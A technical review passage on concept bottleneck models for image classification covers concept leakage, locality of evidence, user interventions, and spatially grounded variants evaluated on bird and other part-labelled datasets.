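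An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two species are equally common, and the beak looks curved on 80% of birds of species A and 20% of species B. The model computes its "curved beak" score from the whole bird, and marks the concept "present" for 98% of A and 2% of B. For one photograph, the probability of A based on the other concepts is 92%. The user sees a straight beak and sets the concept to "absent". Given how often each species' beak looks straight, this should lower the probability of A to 74%, so A is still the best answer. But the label predictor has learned to treat the concept as nearly conclusive, so it lowers the probability to 19% and predicts B.

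This argument applies to sequential and joint training. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels, so those labels determine what "curved beak" means. If the labels are instance-level and accurate, that meaning is close to what a user sees. With class-level labels, every bird of species A counts as having a curved beak, so the label predictor again treats the concept as conclusive. Independent training alone therefore doesn't solve the problem on CUB.

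Class-level labels also weaken the usual tests of interventions, in which researchers simulate a user by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. On CUB, these labels come from the species' list of attributes, not from what a person could see in the photograph. If accuracy rises, the model can use that list, but it may not benefit from corrections made by a person looking at the photograph.

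### Is context legitimate evidence?

People use context too. Someone who recognises a blue jay can infer its tail colour even when a branch hides the tail. If the aim is only to list the bird's attributes, a model that predicts tail colour from the tail alone discards useful information.

When concepts serve as an explanation, the user needs to know whether they are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a model predicts five concepts, each correctly 90% of the time. If each prediction comes from its own body part and the errors are independent, all five will be wrong in about one image in 100,000. If all five come from the head, they can all be wrong in one image in ten. In both cases, the user sees five concepts that agree. An expert who inferred the tail colour from the species could say so, but a CBM's score doesn't show whether the tail was visible or the model inferred its colour.

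Another objection to locality is that some concepts, such as a bird's overall size, don't belong to one part. Raman and colleagues reply that the local region of such a concept is the whole image, so every predictor of it respects locality. This keeps the definition consistent, but it also means that no test based on regions would detect if a model infers such a concept indirectly, for example "medium-sized" from the species.

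A locality requirement can also be too strict, because the model that uses the background to correct for a colour cast would fail it. For explanations and corrections, it is more useful to test whether the score changes when the named part changes and the rest of the bird stays the same.

### Changing one attribute of a bird

Bader and colleagues designed SUB, the benchmark of synthetic birds, to test this. They first had to overcome a similar problem in the image generator. When they asked it for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it tended to produce an ordinary blue jay.

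The method therefore generates two images together from the same random noise. One shows the blue jay, and the other shows a bird that is easier to draw with a yellow crown. The generator removes noise step by step. Where its noise predictions for the two images are similar, the method uses their average for both. It does less of this averaging as the images develop. Only the blue jay image goes into the dataset.

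Bader and colleagues generated 500 images for each combination of species and new attribute. They used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to check for the attribute, and kept the 50 images on which the model was most confident. Human annotators then helped them remove unreliable attributes and combinations. The final dataset has 38,400 images, covering 33 species and 768 combinations. Of its 32 new attributes, 17 are among the 112 concepts that CBMs usually learn from CUB, and the annotators judged the labels for these to be 98.9% correct.

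The table shows the results Alshami and colleagues reported for six CBMs in November 2026. The last column is 100% minus each model's score for correctly marking the old attribute as absent.

| Model | Marked the new attribute as present | Marked the old attribute as present |
|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| CEM | 32.6% | 47.7% |
| MCBM | 32.9% | 41.1% |
| AR-CBM | 33.9% | 49.8% |
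| SCBM, global | 30.7% | 48.9% |
| SCBM, amortised | 33.9% | 47.9% |

All six models marked the old attribute as present more often than the new one, although only the new one was visible. This is strong evidence that the rest of the bird influences the concept scores, sometimes enough to override the visible part. The comparison is imperfect because the old attributes may be more common in CUB than the new ones, which would make models more likely to predict them.

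The results also show that the models don't simply recognise the original species and output its concepts. If they did, they would almost never mark the new attribute as present and would almost always mark the old one. The scores may respond partly to the changed attribute, or the models may mistake the altered bird for another species.

Training choices can change the scores a lot. The CEM that Bader and colleagues tested detected the new attribute in 45.7% of cases and marked the old one in 12.8%. However, its concept accuracy on CUB was 81%, compared with 96% for the CEM in *CBM-Bench*, so the two models probably differed in training. CBMs trained on the crowdworkers' degree of certainty, instead of yes-or-no labels, marked the old attribute in 6–8% of cases. But they also detected the new one in only 6–13%, so they probably answered "absent" most of the time. A version with a separate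 network for each concept detected the new attribute in 0.4% of cases, probably for the same reason.

### Can a model represent correlations openly?

Stochastic CBMs (SCBMs) are a possible compromise because they model how concepts occur together instead of predicting each one separately. An SCBM predicts an average score for each concept and a covariance matrix, which describes how the scores vary together. The global version uses the same matrix for every image, while the amortised version computes one for each image.

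The matrix allows one correction to update other concepts. Suppose two scores follow a joint normal distribution with averages m₁ and m₂, v₁₁ is the variance of the first score, and v₁₂ is the covariance between the two. If a user sets the first score to s₁, the expected value of the second becomes

m₂ + (v₁₂ / v₁₁) · (s₁ − m₁).

If "striped tail" and "striped wing" have a positive covariance, raising the tail score also raises the wing score. The user can see this dependence, which in an ordinary CBM is hidden inside the concept predictor.

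But the matrix only describes relations between outputs. The averages still come from a network that can use the whole image, so nothing in the design makes the wing score depend on the wing. Neither SCBM clearly did better than the other models in the SUB results. Passing on a correction could even cause errors on an unusual bird. For example, if a user changed a blue jay's crown concept to yellow, the model might wrongly change other concepts to match species that normally have yellow crowns.

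### Leakage is a different problem

A concept score leaks when it carries more information about the label or other concepts than the concept's true value does. Raman and colleagues treat leakage and non-locality as separate problems, and each can occur without the other.

A concept predictor can leak information about the species even when it is local. Suppose there are four equally common species: one with scarlet wings, one with brick-red wings and two with no red on their wings. A predictor that uses only the wing gives "red wing" a score of 0.9 for the scarlet species, 0.7 for the brick-red one and 0.1 for the other two. It always classifies the concept correctly, but its score also distinguishes the two red-winged species.

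A concept prediction can be non-local without leakage. Suppose red wings and striped heads always occur together. A predictor can then use the head to output exactly 1 or 0 for "red wing". Its output equals the true label on every image, so it contains no information beyond the label, but the evidence comes from the wrong part of the bird.

Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with 36,369 knee X-rays. For each of the ten concepts, they trained CBMs with only that concept, so the label predictor received a single number. They compared the CBMs' root-mean-square errors in the arthritis grade with those of an "oracle", a label predictor that received the concept's true value.

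| Model | Error with one concept, range over ten | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

When predicting the grade from a single concept, the joint CBM had a lower error than the oracle, whichever concept was used. It couldn't have done so much better if its score for that concept had contained only the concept's true value. Its accuracy with one concept was also nearly the same as with all ten, so that one score must have contained most of the model's information about the grade. With all ten concepts, the oracle was far better than any CBM, because the true values together nearly determine the grade.

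The independent CBM had a slightly lower error than the oracle for six of the ten concepts, even though both used the same label predictor and the concept predictor was never trained on the grade. Predicted scores can fall between the values radiologists assign and may partly reflect the general severity of the arthritis. Training on the label therefore seems to increase leakage greatly, but it isn't the only source of leakage.

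These errors don't show where in the X-ray the extra information came from. The joint CBM could have used finer detail at the named place on the bone, which would be local evidence, or signs of arthritis elsewhere in the knee.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and the mutual information I(c, y) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once c is known. If cᵢ is the true value of concept i and ĉᵢ the predicted score, the concepts-task leakage (CTL) of that concept is

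CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y)).

A model's CTL is the average over its concepts. In the four-species example, the uncertainty about the species is 2 bits. The true value of "red wing" removes 1 bit, and the three-valued score removes 1.5 bits, so the CTL is 1.5/2 − 1/2 = 0.25. The predictor that uses the head to output exactly 1 or 0 has a CTL of zero.

A second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), tests whether two predicted concepts share more information than their true values do:

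ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Parisini and colleagues also give an example of why accuracy can't reveal leakage. They trained two CBMs on 3dshapes, a set of simple generated scenes, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. They then replaced the predicted concept scores with their true values. Since none of the predictions was wrong, this only changed scores such as 0.8 to 1. One model kept its accuracy, but the other's fell by 67 percentage points, so its label predictor must have relied on the exact values of the scores. The only difference in training was that the concept loss had a tenth of the weight in the second model that it had in the first.

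Across eight datasets and variants, CTL correlated with the accuracy lost after full correction, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. On CUB, the correlation was 0.72 for CTL, 0.67 for ICL and 0.44 for the Oracle Impurity Score, which Furby and colleagues had used for the playing cards. The correlation for the Oracle Impurity Score wasn't statistically significant.

The experiments suggest four causes of leakage:

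- **Weak concept supervision.** Leakage generally fell as the concept loss received more weight, but never reached zero in models with graded scores.
- **Scores with too much room.** A yes-or-no concept needs one of two values, but a graded score or a vector can carry much more. CEM's label predictor uses vectors, and removing 90% of the concepts from its training on CUB left its species accuracy almost unchanged.
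- **Missing concepts.** In 14 of 15 comparisons, leakage was higher when the researchers removed some of the concepts that the label depends on.
- **A label predictor that is too simple.** When the label depended on the concepts in a non-linear way but the label predictor was linear, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons.

Models that passed only yes-or-no concepts to an independently trained label predictor had almost no leakage, but their concepts could still come from the wrong part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues point out that, with class-level labels, the full list of yes-or-no concepts can still identify the species. A model that recognised the species and looked up its concepts would have a CTL of zero.

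CTL can also miss a concept whose meaning has changed. If the "red wing" score measures a striped head instead, and both features are equally informative about the species, the two terms in the formula cancel. Low leakage is useful evidence that the scores contain no extra information, but it can't replace a test of locality.

### When the concept list is incomplete

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is often a mistake. Real concept lists rarely include everything the label depends on, so a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. PartImageNet is an extreme case, with 40 part concepts for 158 classes. Alshami and colleagues found that a label predictor given the true concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. CBMs with yes-or-no concepts reached 9–10%, while those with graded scores or vectors reached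 71–75%. Nearly all of this difference must come from information the concept names don't express.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions. Let C be the true concepts, Y the label, X the image and R the part of the model's representation that carries the extra information. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

which means that R contains everything in the image that helps to predict the label once the concepts are known. The second requires the information about each named concept to be in the component that changes when a user corrects it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this "localization", but it concerns a place in the representation, not in the image.

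To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss on the label prediction made after all the concepts are set to their true values. An experiment on CUB with only 22 concepts compared a model that had 500 additional unnamed units with an independent CBM that had none.

| Measure | Model with 500 extra units | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUC for the concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |

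The leaky model also benefited more from corrections. Its label predictor seemed to use the concepts in a similar way to the independent CBM's. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the independent CBM, compared with 4.5 for two independent CBMs from different random starting points. Without the extra loss, only 2.0 matched.

This is good evidence that leakage doesn't always make corrections useless, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the prediction. Five hundred unnamed units can have a large combined effect even if each has a small weight, and they presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation of an accurate prediction is still useful. That may be true for bird species, but Parisini and colleagues describe a case where it could be dangerous. A model recommends cancer treatment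 using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model's score for tumour grade also encodes information about the spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

The two kinds of leakage may also deserve different treatment. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts well-controlled leakage about the label when concepts are missing, but argues that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. Parisini and colleagues note that leakage between concepts can help a model correct its own errors. This improves accuracy but makes it harder to treat the concepts as separate evidence.

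*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) proves that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. It constructs a case where the second condition holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely, yet replacing a predicted concept with its true value increases the expected loss.

A correct concept value can make the label prediction worse. Suppose an unnamed unit becomes active whenever the "red wing" score is likely to be wrong, and the label predictor has learned to reverse the score when this happens. If a user corrects the score but the unit stays active, the label predictor reverses the corrected score.

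The theorem allows the harm to be arbitrarily large, but this depends on using squared error, which has no upper limit. Correcting a yes-or-no concept can affect the label only on images where the concept was predicted wrongly. If that is 5% of images, the correction can lower label accuracy by at most five percentage points, though errors in many concepts could add up.

Verghese and colleagues also point out that users will rarely correct every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga's loss trains the model for the case where all concepts are correct, but not for cases where only some have been corrected. They therefore add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the label loss. Using both losses made harmful partial corrections much less common and less severe, without reducing concept or label accuracy.

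None of this justifies using the wrong part of the image, because the two conditions for benign leakage concern the information in the concept scores and the extra units, not which pixels it came from. A model could meet both conditions while predicting "red wing" from the head.

### Purity and intervention risk

*CBM-Bench* combines leakage and localisation with a third property, purity, which measures whether each true concept matches just one predicted concept. For each pair of a true and a predicted concept, Alshami and colleagues calculate the variation of information (VI), the sum of the uncertainties that remain about each concept when the other is known. They convert it into an agreement score, 1/(1 + VI). Purity is the best agreement for a true concept minus the second best, averaged over all concepts.

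Models with yes-or-no concepts had higher purity than those with graded scores or vectors on all three datasets, and almost no leakage. But purity depends partly on the dataset, so differences between datasets are weak evidence about the models. Suppose a model predicts unrelated concepts perfectly, and VI is measured in bits. If each concept is present in half of the images, the best agreement is 1 and the second best is 1/3, so purity is 0.67. If each is present in only 5% of images, purity is 0.36, because two rare concepts agree on the many images where both are absent. If every concept always occurs with another, purity is zero.

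The benchmark's intervention risk adds the three properties:

risk = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity).

The risk score can range from 0 to 3, and lower is better. Models with yes-or-no concepts had lower risk but were often less accurate, especially on PartImageNet. Alshami and colleagues call the formula a heuristic and recommend reporting its parts separately.

The formula assumes that a change of 0.1 in any of the three terms is equally harmful, and that the harms add up without affecting one another. It also assumes that EPG measures localisation properly, which is doubtful, especially on CUB. Even a perfect model would have a risk of at least 0.33 with yes-or-no concepts, because its purity can't exceed 0.67. Most importantly, the formula doesn't include results from actual corrections, so it can flag a model for closer inspection but doesn't estimate how often interventions will go wrong.

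### Would users notice?

People easily recognised the altered attributes in SUB, but the researchers had asked them about those attributes directly. A user with 112 concepts to check may not look at the relevant one, and has less reason to look if the species prediction seems plausible.

Saliency maps might help by showing that the "curved beak" score comes from the plumage. They could also mislead, since a map that happens to cover the beak can make a species-based prediction look well founded. Testing this requires people to use the explanations with and without the maps on images where the model is wrong. The user study by Alshami and colleagues instead tested whether their automatic scores agreed with people's judgements of how many different things a discovered concept responds to. They leave broader studies of how people interpret and correct concepts to future work.

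Measuring trust wouldn't answer the question either. The melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues reports in its title that explanations increased dermatologists' trust and confidence. Extra confidence helps when the explanation is right, but when a concept prediction relies on the wrong evidence, it could make a doctor less likely to catch the error.

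## Can architecture or region labels make concepts rely on the right part?

Training with region labels can place a concept's saliency map on the named part almost every time with little loss of accuracy, and labelling a small share of the training images is often enough. Changing the architecture alone has worked less well. But a well-placed map doesn't show that the prediction depends on that part. In one experiment on bird photographs, region training moved nearly all the maps to the right place without making the concept scores more sensitive to the parts. Adding a training objective that compares hiding the right part with hiding another one did increase that sensitivity.

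### Scoring concepts by their best-matching patches

Huang and colleagues found that an average concept in the original CBM failed their trustworthiness test on 74% to 88% of the images that contained it, depending on the underlying network. Because they suspected average pooling as the cause, their alternative, ProtoCBM, keeps the positions separate. It learns 2,000 prototypes, which are vectors that each represent a recurring piece of an image. The model compares prototype qⱼ with the feature vector z(p) at every position p and keeps the best match:

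aⱼ = max over p of sim(z(p), qⱼ).

A linear layer then computes all the concept scores from these 2,000 values. Each value comes from one position, but a concept score can combine prototypes from anywhere on the bird. Nothing described so far prevents the layer from giving the largest weight in the "red wing" score to a prototype that matches heads.

Huang and colleagues therefore added three losses:

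- **Cross-layer alignment** compares the last feature map with an early one, which is closer to the pixels. Two positions that look alike in the early map should also look alike in the last one.
- **Cross-image alignment** flips or rotates the image and requires the feature map to flip or rotate with it.
- **Prediction alignment** pulls together the map centres of concepts that name the same part, and pushes apart those of concepts that name different parts.

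None of the losses uses the position of a part in an image. Prediction alignment needs a list of which concepts belong to the same part, but the list doesn't include that part's location. If all the wing concepts had their maps on the head and all the head concepts had theirs on the wing, the loss would be the same as if the maps were correct, provided the two groups were the same size.

The table shows the results on CUB with a ResNet-34.

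| Model | Concept Trustworthiness Score | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | – | 82.3% |
| Original CBM | 21.1% | 79.1% |
| ProtoCBM, prototypes only | 43.2% | 80.3% |
| + cross-layer alignment | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| + prediction alignment | 64.1% | 80.4% |
| + cross-image alignment | 70.5% | 81.1% |

Across eight networks, the full ProtoCBM scored 42.4% to 70.5%. However, Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++ maps for the earlier CBMs, while for ProtoCBM they averaged the model's own maps for the ten prototypes with the largest weights. The choice of map can change a localisation score a great deal, so some of the improvement may come from this difference. When they blacked out the named part, ProtoCBM's concept accuracy fell significantly. This suggests that its predictions did depend on the part, though they did not black out a different part as a control.

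Saralajew and colleagues point out that such losses encourage locality without guaranteeing it. Their small-patch model guarantees locality, but it still used the head to predict wing concepts.

### Matching segmented parts to example images

A stricter approach is to cut the part out before predicting anything about it. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, introduced a prototype-grounded concept model (PGCM) that works in four steps:

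1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts and blanks out everything else.
2. The model compares each part with a set of prototypes and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1.
3. Each prototype has a probability for every concept. The part's concept probabilities are the weighted average of these, rounded to "present" or "absent".
4. The label predictor receives only the rounded concepts.

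Halfway through training, the method replaces each prototype with the most similar part from a training image. A user can then look at a table of these parts and their concepts, check whether the concepts are visible, and relabel or delete any prototype whose concepts are wrong. Colamonaco and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits after mislabelling 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Deleting the mislabelled prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

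The blanked-out pixels can affect a part's concepts only by influencing where the segmentation network draws the boundary. But this guarantee applies only to whole parts, so correlations between concepts on the same part can persist. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photos, the parts were skin, hair, lips and nose. One skin prototype has the concepts "heavy makeup", "no beard" and "pale skin", so a face that closely matches it gets all three.

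On CUB, there is no guarantee that concepts rely on the right part, because Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole photograph as a single part. They also trained the model on ResNet-18 feature vectors rather than images. With 350 prototypes for 200 species, the model could still infer the concepts from the species. PGCM matched the ordinary CBM there (63.4% and 63.6% species accuracy), but this comparison does not measure how much locality reduces accuracy. On CelebA, where the model used segmented parts, PGCM had 78.5% concept accuracy and 83.0% label accuracy, compared with 81.3% and 84.0% for the CBM.

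### Giving wing concepts only the wing token

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, from June 2026, fixes in advance which part each concept may use. Its model, PF-CBM, starts from the features that DINOv3, a general-purpose vision transformer, computes for a grid of 32 by 32 patches. DINOv3 stays frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it. For each of 12 body parts, PF-CBM combines the patches into one vector, called a token. Patch p contributes to the token of part k with a weight proportional to

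g(p) · exp( qₖ·K(p)/√d − ‖p − μₖ‖² / 2σₖ² ).

Here g(p) estimates whether the patch shows the bird at all. K(p) is a linear function of the patch's features, and its product with the learned vector qₖ measures how well the patch matches the part. Both vectors have d entries. The last term favours patches near μₖ, the part's usual position in the image, and σₖ sets how strongly.

A fixed list assigns 293 of CUB's 312 attributes to a part. The score for concept c is then

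s_c = w_c · t₍part of c₎ + b_c,

where t is the token of that part. The other 19 attributes describe the bird's overall size and shape, and they use a separate token for the whole bird.

This guarantees that changing the beak token can't change the score for "red wing". But the model could still learn to gather the wing token from the head. To prevent this, a further loss moves the centre of each part's attention (its weights over the patches) towards the part's CUB keypoint. The table shows how many training images need keypoints. A peak counts as a hit if it is within one patch of the keypoint, as a random patch would be about 0.9% of the time.

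| Training images with keypoints | Hits | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| about 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| about 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| about 539 | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Without keypoints, the fixed list is almost useless for localisation. The "wing" token, for example, rarely comes from the wing. Keypoints on only 27 images are enough to get three quarters of the hits that full annotation gives. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy stays within a point of the fully supervised baseline even without keypoints, but the gap in the table is about 2.5 points.

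Even when a token's attention is on the right part, the features there can contain information from elsewhere in the image, as in other deep networks. Freezing DINOv3 keeps training from adding more of this information, but a concept's weights can still use what is already there. A direct check would be to hide the head in the photograph, recompute the features and see whether the wing concepts change. The paper instead measures where the attention falls, which can't show whether a concept relies on information from other parts.

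The species predictions suggest that the tokens contain a lot of extra information. Ramachandram also trained a sequential version, in which the species loss never affects the concept scores. Its 112 concept scores were enough to identify 69.7% of the birds. Saralajew and colleagues identified only 37.5% from the crowdworkers' marks for the same number of concepts, and 25% with their small-patch model trained on such marks. Some of the difference could come from legitimate detail, but some probably comes from other parts of the bird.

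With all 312 concepts, the jointly trained model identified 89.0% of the birds and the sequentially trained one 77.1%. Randomly corrupting half of the concepts nearly destroyed the sequential model's accuracy but barely affected the joint model's, which is a sign of leakage in the joint model.

### One evidence map per concept

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, from November 2026, introduces the Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model (EA-CBM), which trains on labelled regions directly. Its underlying network is a vision transformer from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Only the transformer's last block changes during training. The transformer gives a feature vector F(p) for each cell p of a 16 by 16 grid. Each concept has a filter w and a constant b, which give every cell an evidence value:

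e(p) = w·F(p) + b.

The concept score z is the average of e(p) over the 256 cells, and a linear classifier predicts the label from the concept scores, so the prediction is calculated from the maps. Grad-CAM applied to the last layer gives the same map without the constant b and with negative values set to zero.

Three further losses use the regions to influence which cells supply the evidence. At each training step, the method picks one concept that is present in the image and has a labelled region.

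**The matching loss** teaches the model which filter belongs to which part. It averages the features inside the region to get a vector r, and compares r with the filters of all the labelled concepts:

L_match = −log [ exp(cos(r, w)/0.12) / Σ_d exp(cos(r, w_d)/0.12) ].

Here w is the filter of the chosen concept, and the sum runs over all concepts d with a label for that image. With two concepts, the loss is 0.17 if the cosine similarity is 0.5 for the right filter and 0.3 for the other, and 1.84 if the similarities are swapped. Unlike concept labels alone, this loss can separate "red wing" from "striped head" even if every training image shows both, because swapping the two filters would increase it.

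**The grounding loss** controls the rest of the map. Let m(p) = w·F(p) be the evidence without the constant, and s(u) = log(1 + eᵘ), which is close to zero for very negative u and grows steadily for positive u. Then

L_ground = ½ · [ average of s(−m(p)/0.2) inside the region + average of s(m(p)/0.2) outside it ].

Evidence for a concept should be positive inside its region and negative outside. The loss averages over the cells inside and outside the region separately, then weights the two averages equally. An eye that fills a single cell therefore has as much influence on the loss as the other 255 cells together, whereas it would have little influence if every cell counted equally.

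**The perturbation loss** tests the model's response to changes in the image. It covers the target region with a mixture of blurred image, column averages and noise, and does the same to control regions elsewhere on the object. Let T be the fall in the concept score when the target is covered, and C the fall when a control is covered. For one control, the loss is

L_pert = s(0.25 − (T − C)) + ½ · s(0.25 − T) + ½ · h(C),

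where h(C) is C²/2 for small changes and grows linearly for large ones. The three terms require the target to matter more than the control, the score to fall when the target disappears, and the control to have little effect. If both falls are 1, the loss is 1.27. If covering the target lowers the score by 2 and covering the control lowers it by 0.1, the loss is 0.26.

The model needs regions only in training. Afterwards, it predicts concepts and labels from the image alone.

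### Maps in the right place

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* compares EA-CBM with twelve other CBMs on six datasets with labelled regions: CUB, Pascal-Part, FunnyBirds, CelebA, PACO-LVIS (parts of everyday objects) and MonuMAI (architectural elements on building facades). All the models use the same CLIP network. The table gives their Concept Trustworthiness Scores (CTS) under the looser rule, in which the box around the peak only has to touch the region. The second column gives the range for five CBMs that learn from concept labels and have no special spatial design. They include the sequential CBM, the joint CBM and CEM.

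| Dataset | Five CBMs with concept labels | SL-CBM | ProtoCBM | PGCM | EA-CBM without region losses | EA-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | 45.1–52.7 | 43.4 | 32.7 | 46.2 | 39.9 | 83.2 |
| Pascal-Part | 51.7–59.5 | 42.9 | 36.0 | 50.9 | 35.6 | 89.7 |
| MonuMAI | 49.5–64.5 | 52.4 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 49.2 | 91.0 |
| FunnyBirds | 69.7–88.2 | 47.7 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 33.2 | 99.4 |
| CUB | 36.0–56.2 | 24.3 | 27.6 | 51.7 | 17.8 | 98.4 |
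| CelebA | 79.4–86.8 | 66.7 | 62.9 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 99.9 |

EA-CBM scored 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points higher than the best of the twelve on each dataset. The advantage was largest for small parts. For regions that cover less than 1% of the image, EA-CBM had a hit rate of 83.8%, averaged over the five datasets with region outlines or boxes, while the sequential CBM, CEM and ProtoCBM had hit rates of 38.8% to 52.1%. A randomly placed peak would hit parts of this size up to about 25% of the time, so these three models did better than chance, but not by much.

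The spatial designs did surprisingly badly without region labels. ProtoCBM and SL-CBM scored lower than all five CBMs with concept labels on every dataset except MonuMAI. *SL-CBM* computes a map for each concept in nearly the same way as EA-CBM, then combines the maps with a summary of the whole image. Its loss favours only a few concepts at each position, but nothing specifies which ones. EA-CBM without its region losses scored lower than all five on all six datasets. Its 17.8% on CUB is close to the 16% expected from random peaks.

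These results conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that ProtoCBM localised concepts far better than the original CBM. Part of the reason may be that *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* uses Grad-CAM for every model instead of ProtoCBM's own maps. It also had to adapt ProtoCBM to a new underlying network. It generally computed the spatial models' maps one layer later than the other models' maps, which could put the spatial models at a disadvantage. But a second comparison used a convolutional version of CLIP and the same layer for every model, and ProtoCBM again scored lower than all five on five of the six datasets. SL-CBM did so on four. So a model that produces a map for each concept doesn't necessarily put those maps in the right place.

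The ablations, which remove one loss at a time, show that the matching loss matters most for placement. Without it, CTS fell from 83.6% to 60.8% on PACO-LVIS and from 98.4% to 91.1% on CUB. Removing the grounding loss lowered CTS by at most 4.3 points. Removing the perturbation loss lowered it by less than one point, except on MonuMAI, where it rose slightly.

A model can place its saliency map on the right part without recognising the concept. On CUB, EA-CBM had a CTS of 98.4% but a mean average precision of only 32.1% for the concepts. Average precision is high if a model ranks images with a concept above those without it. Noisy labels probably lower the precision. But a model could get a perfect CTS if it always found the wing, even if it couldn't tell a red wing from a blue one.

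### Placement and dependence

CTS measures almost exactly what the matching and grounding losses train, so EA-CBM's high scores mainly show that the training worked. As with PF-CBM, the cells over the wing may also contain information about the head, so the "red wing" prediction could still depend on the head even if its map falls on the wing.

The removal tests examine this separately. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* covers the target region with a single average colour, then does the same to one or two controls, which are copies of the region shifted elsewhere on the object. It reports how often covering the target lowers the concept score more than covering the controls does (chance is 50%). It also reports a drop ratio, which is the average difference between the two drops in score divided by the average size of the score change from covering the controls. The table shows the results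 for two of the datasets.

| Dataset | Region losses in training | CTS | Target matters more | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | none | 17.8% | 66.3% | 1.43 |
| CUB | matching and grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% | 1.27 |
| CUB | perturbation only | 23.5% | 95.2% | 4.65 |
| CUB | all three | 98.4% | 96.1% | 4.87 |
| PACO-LVIS | none | 39.9% | 57.1% | 0.47 |
| PACO-LVIS | matching and grounding | 82.9% | 61.3% | 0.59 |
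| PACO-LVIS | perturbation only | 44.4% | 77.2% | 1.53 |
| PACO-LVIS | all three | 83.6% | 78.2% | 1.39 |

On CUB, the matching and grounding losses raised CTS from near chance to almost perfect, but covering the named part had no more effect than before. The perturbation loss made the scores depend much more on the named part but left most of the maps in the wrong place. This is the clearest evidence so far that where a map falls and which part a score depends on are different properties, at least in vision transformers. It also weakens CTS as evidence against the other models, since a model with badly placed maps may still depend on the right part.

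On Pascal-Part, PGCM had a lower CTS than all five CBMs with concept labels, but its drop ratio of 5.60 was higher than EA-CBM's 4.26. Its drop ratio was also higher than EA-CBM's on PACO-LVIS and MonuMAI. This fits PGCM's design, which blanks out everything except the part and so should make changes elsewhere unimportant. EA-CBM did best on all six datasets by the other measure, the share of cases in which covering the target mattered more. Its share was 78% to 100%, compared with 51% to 93% for CEM, ProtoCBM and PGCM.

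The removal tests still give EA-CBM an advantage because it trained on images with covered regions, and the other models generally didn't. It may have learned to lower a concept's score in response to the smudge over a part rather than the missing evidence. The test fills the regions differently from training, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Changing a red wing to a blue one, as the SUB benchmark does with bird attributes, would be a better test because it leaves no smudge.

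The size of the effect also varies by dataset. With all three losses, covering the target lowered the concept score by an average of 3.26 standard deviations on the dataset with the largest effect and 0.20 on the one with the smallest. Covering a control lowered it by at most 0.21 on any dataset.

Training on images with missing parts may make concepts depend on the right part without region labels. The FunnyBirds training set includes birds with missing parts, which are labelled as absent. Without any region losses, covering the target mattered more in 93% of cases for EA-CBM and 83% for CEM, each model's highest figure on any dataset. Images with missing parts penalise a model that infers the tail from the head, though the figures may be high just because simple computer-generated birds are easier.

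### What the labels cost

The models differ in the annotation they need beyond concept labels. The last column compares label accuracy within each study, so its rows aren't comparable with one another.

| Model | Additional annotation | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoCBM | a list of concepts that share a part | 1.4 to 3.1 points above the original CBM |
| PGCM | part masks, or a ready-made segmentation network | 1.0 point below the CBM on CelebA |
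| PF-CBM | a list of each concept's part, and keypoints on some images | 2.1 points higher with keypoints on 27 images than with none |
| EA-CBM | regions on some images | 0.3 points lower to 1.6 points higher than without region losses |

With masks on only 5% of the training images (53 for MonuMAI and 200 for CUB), EA-CBM had a higher CTS than the best of the twelve other models on every dataset, by 8.5 to 26.6 points. When the same 5% were also the only images with concept labels, it still led by 3.4 to 29.3 points, and its label accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated model's.

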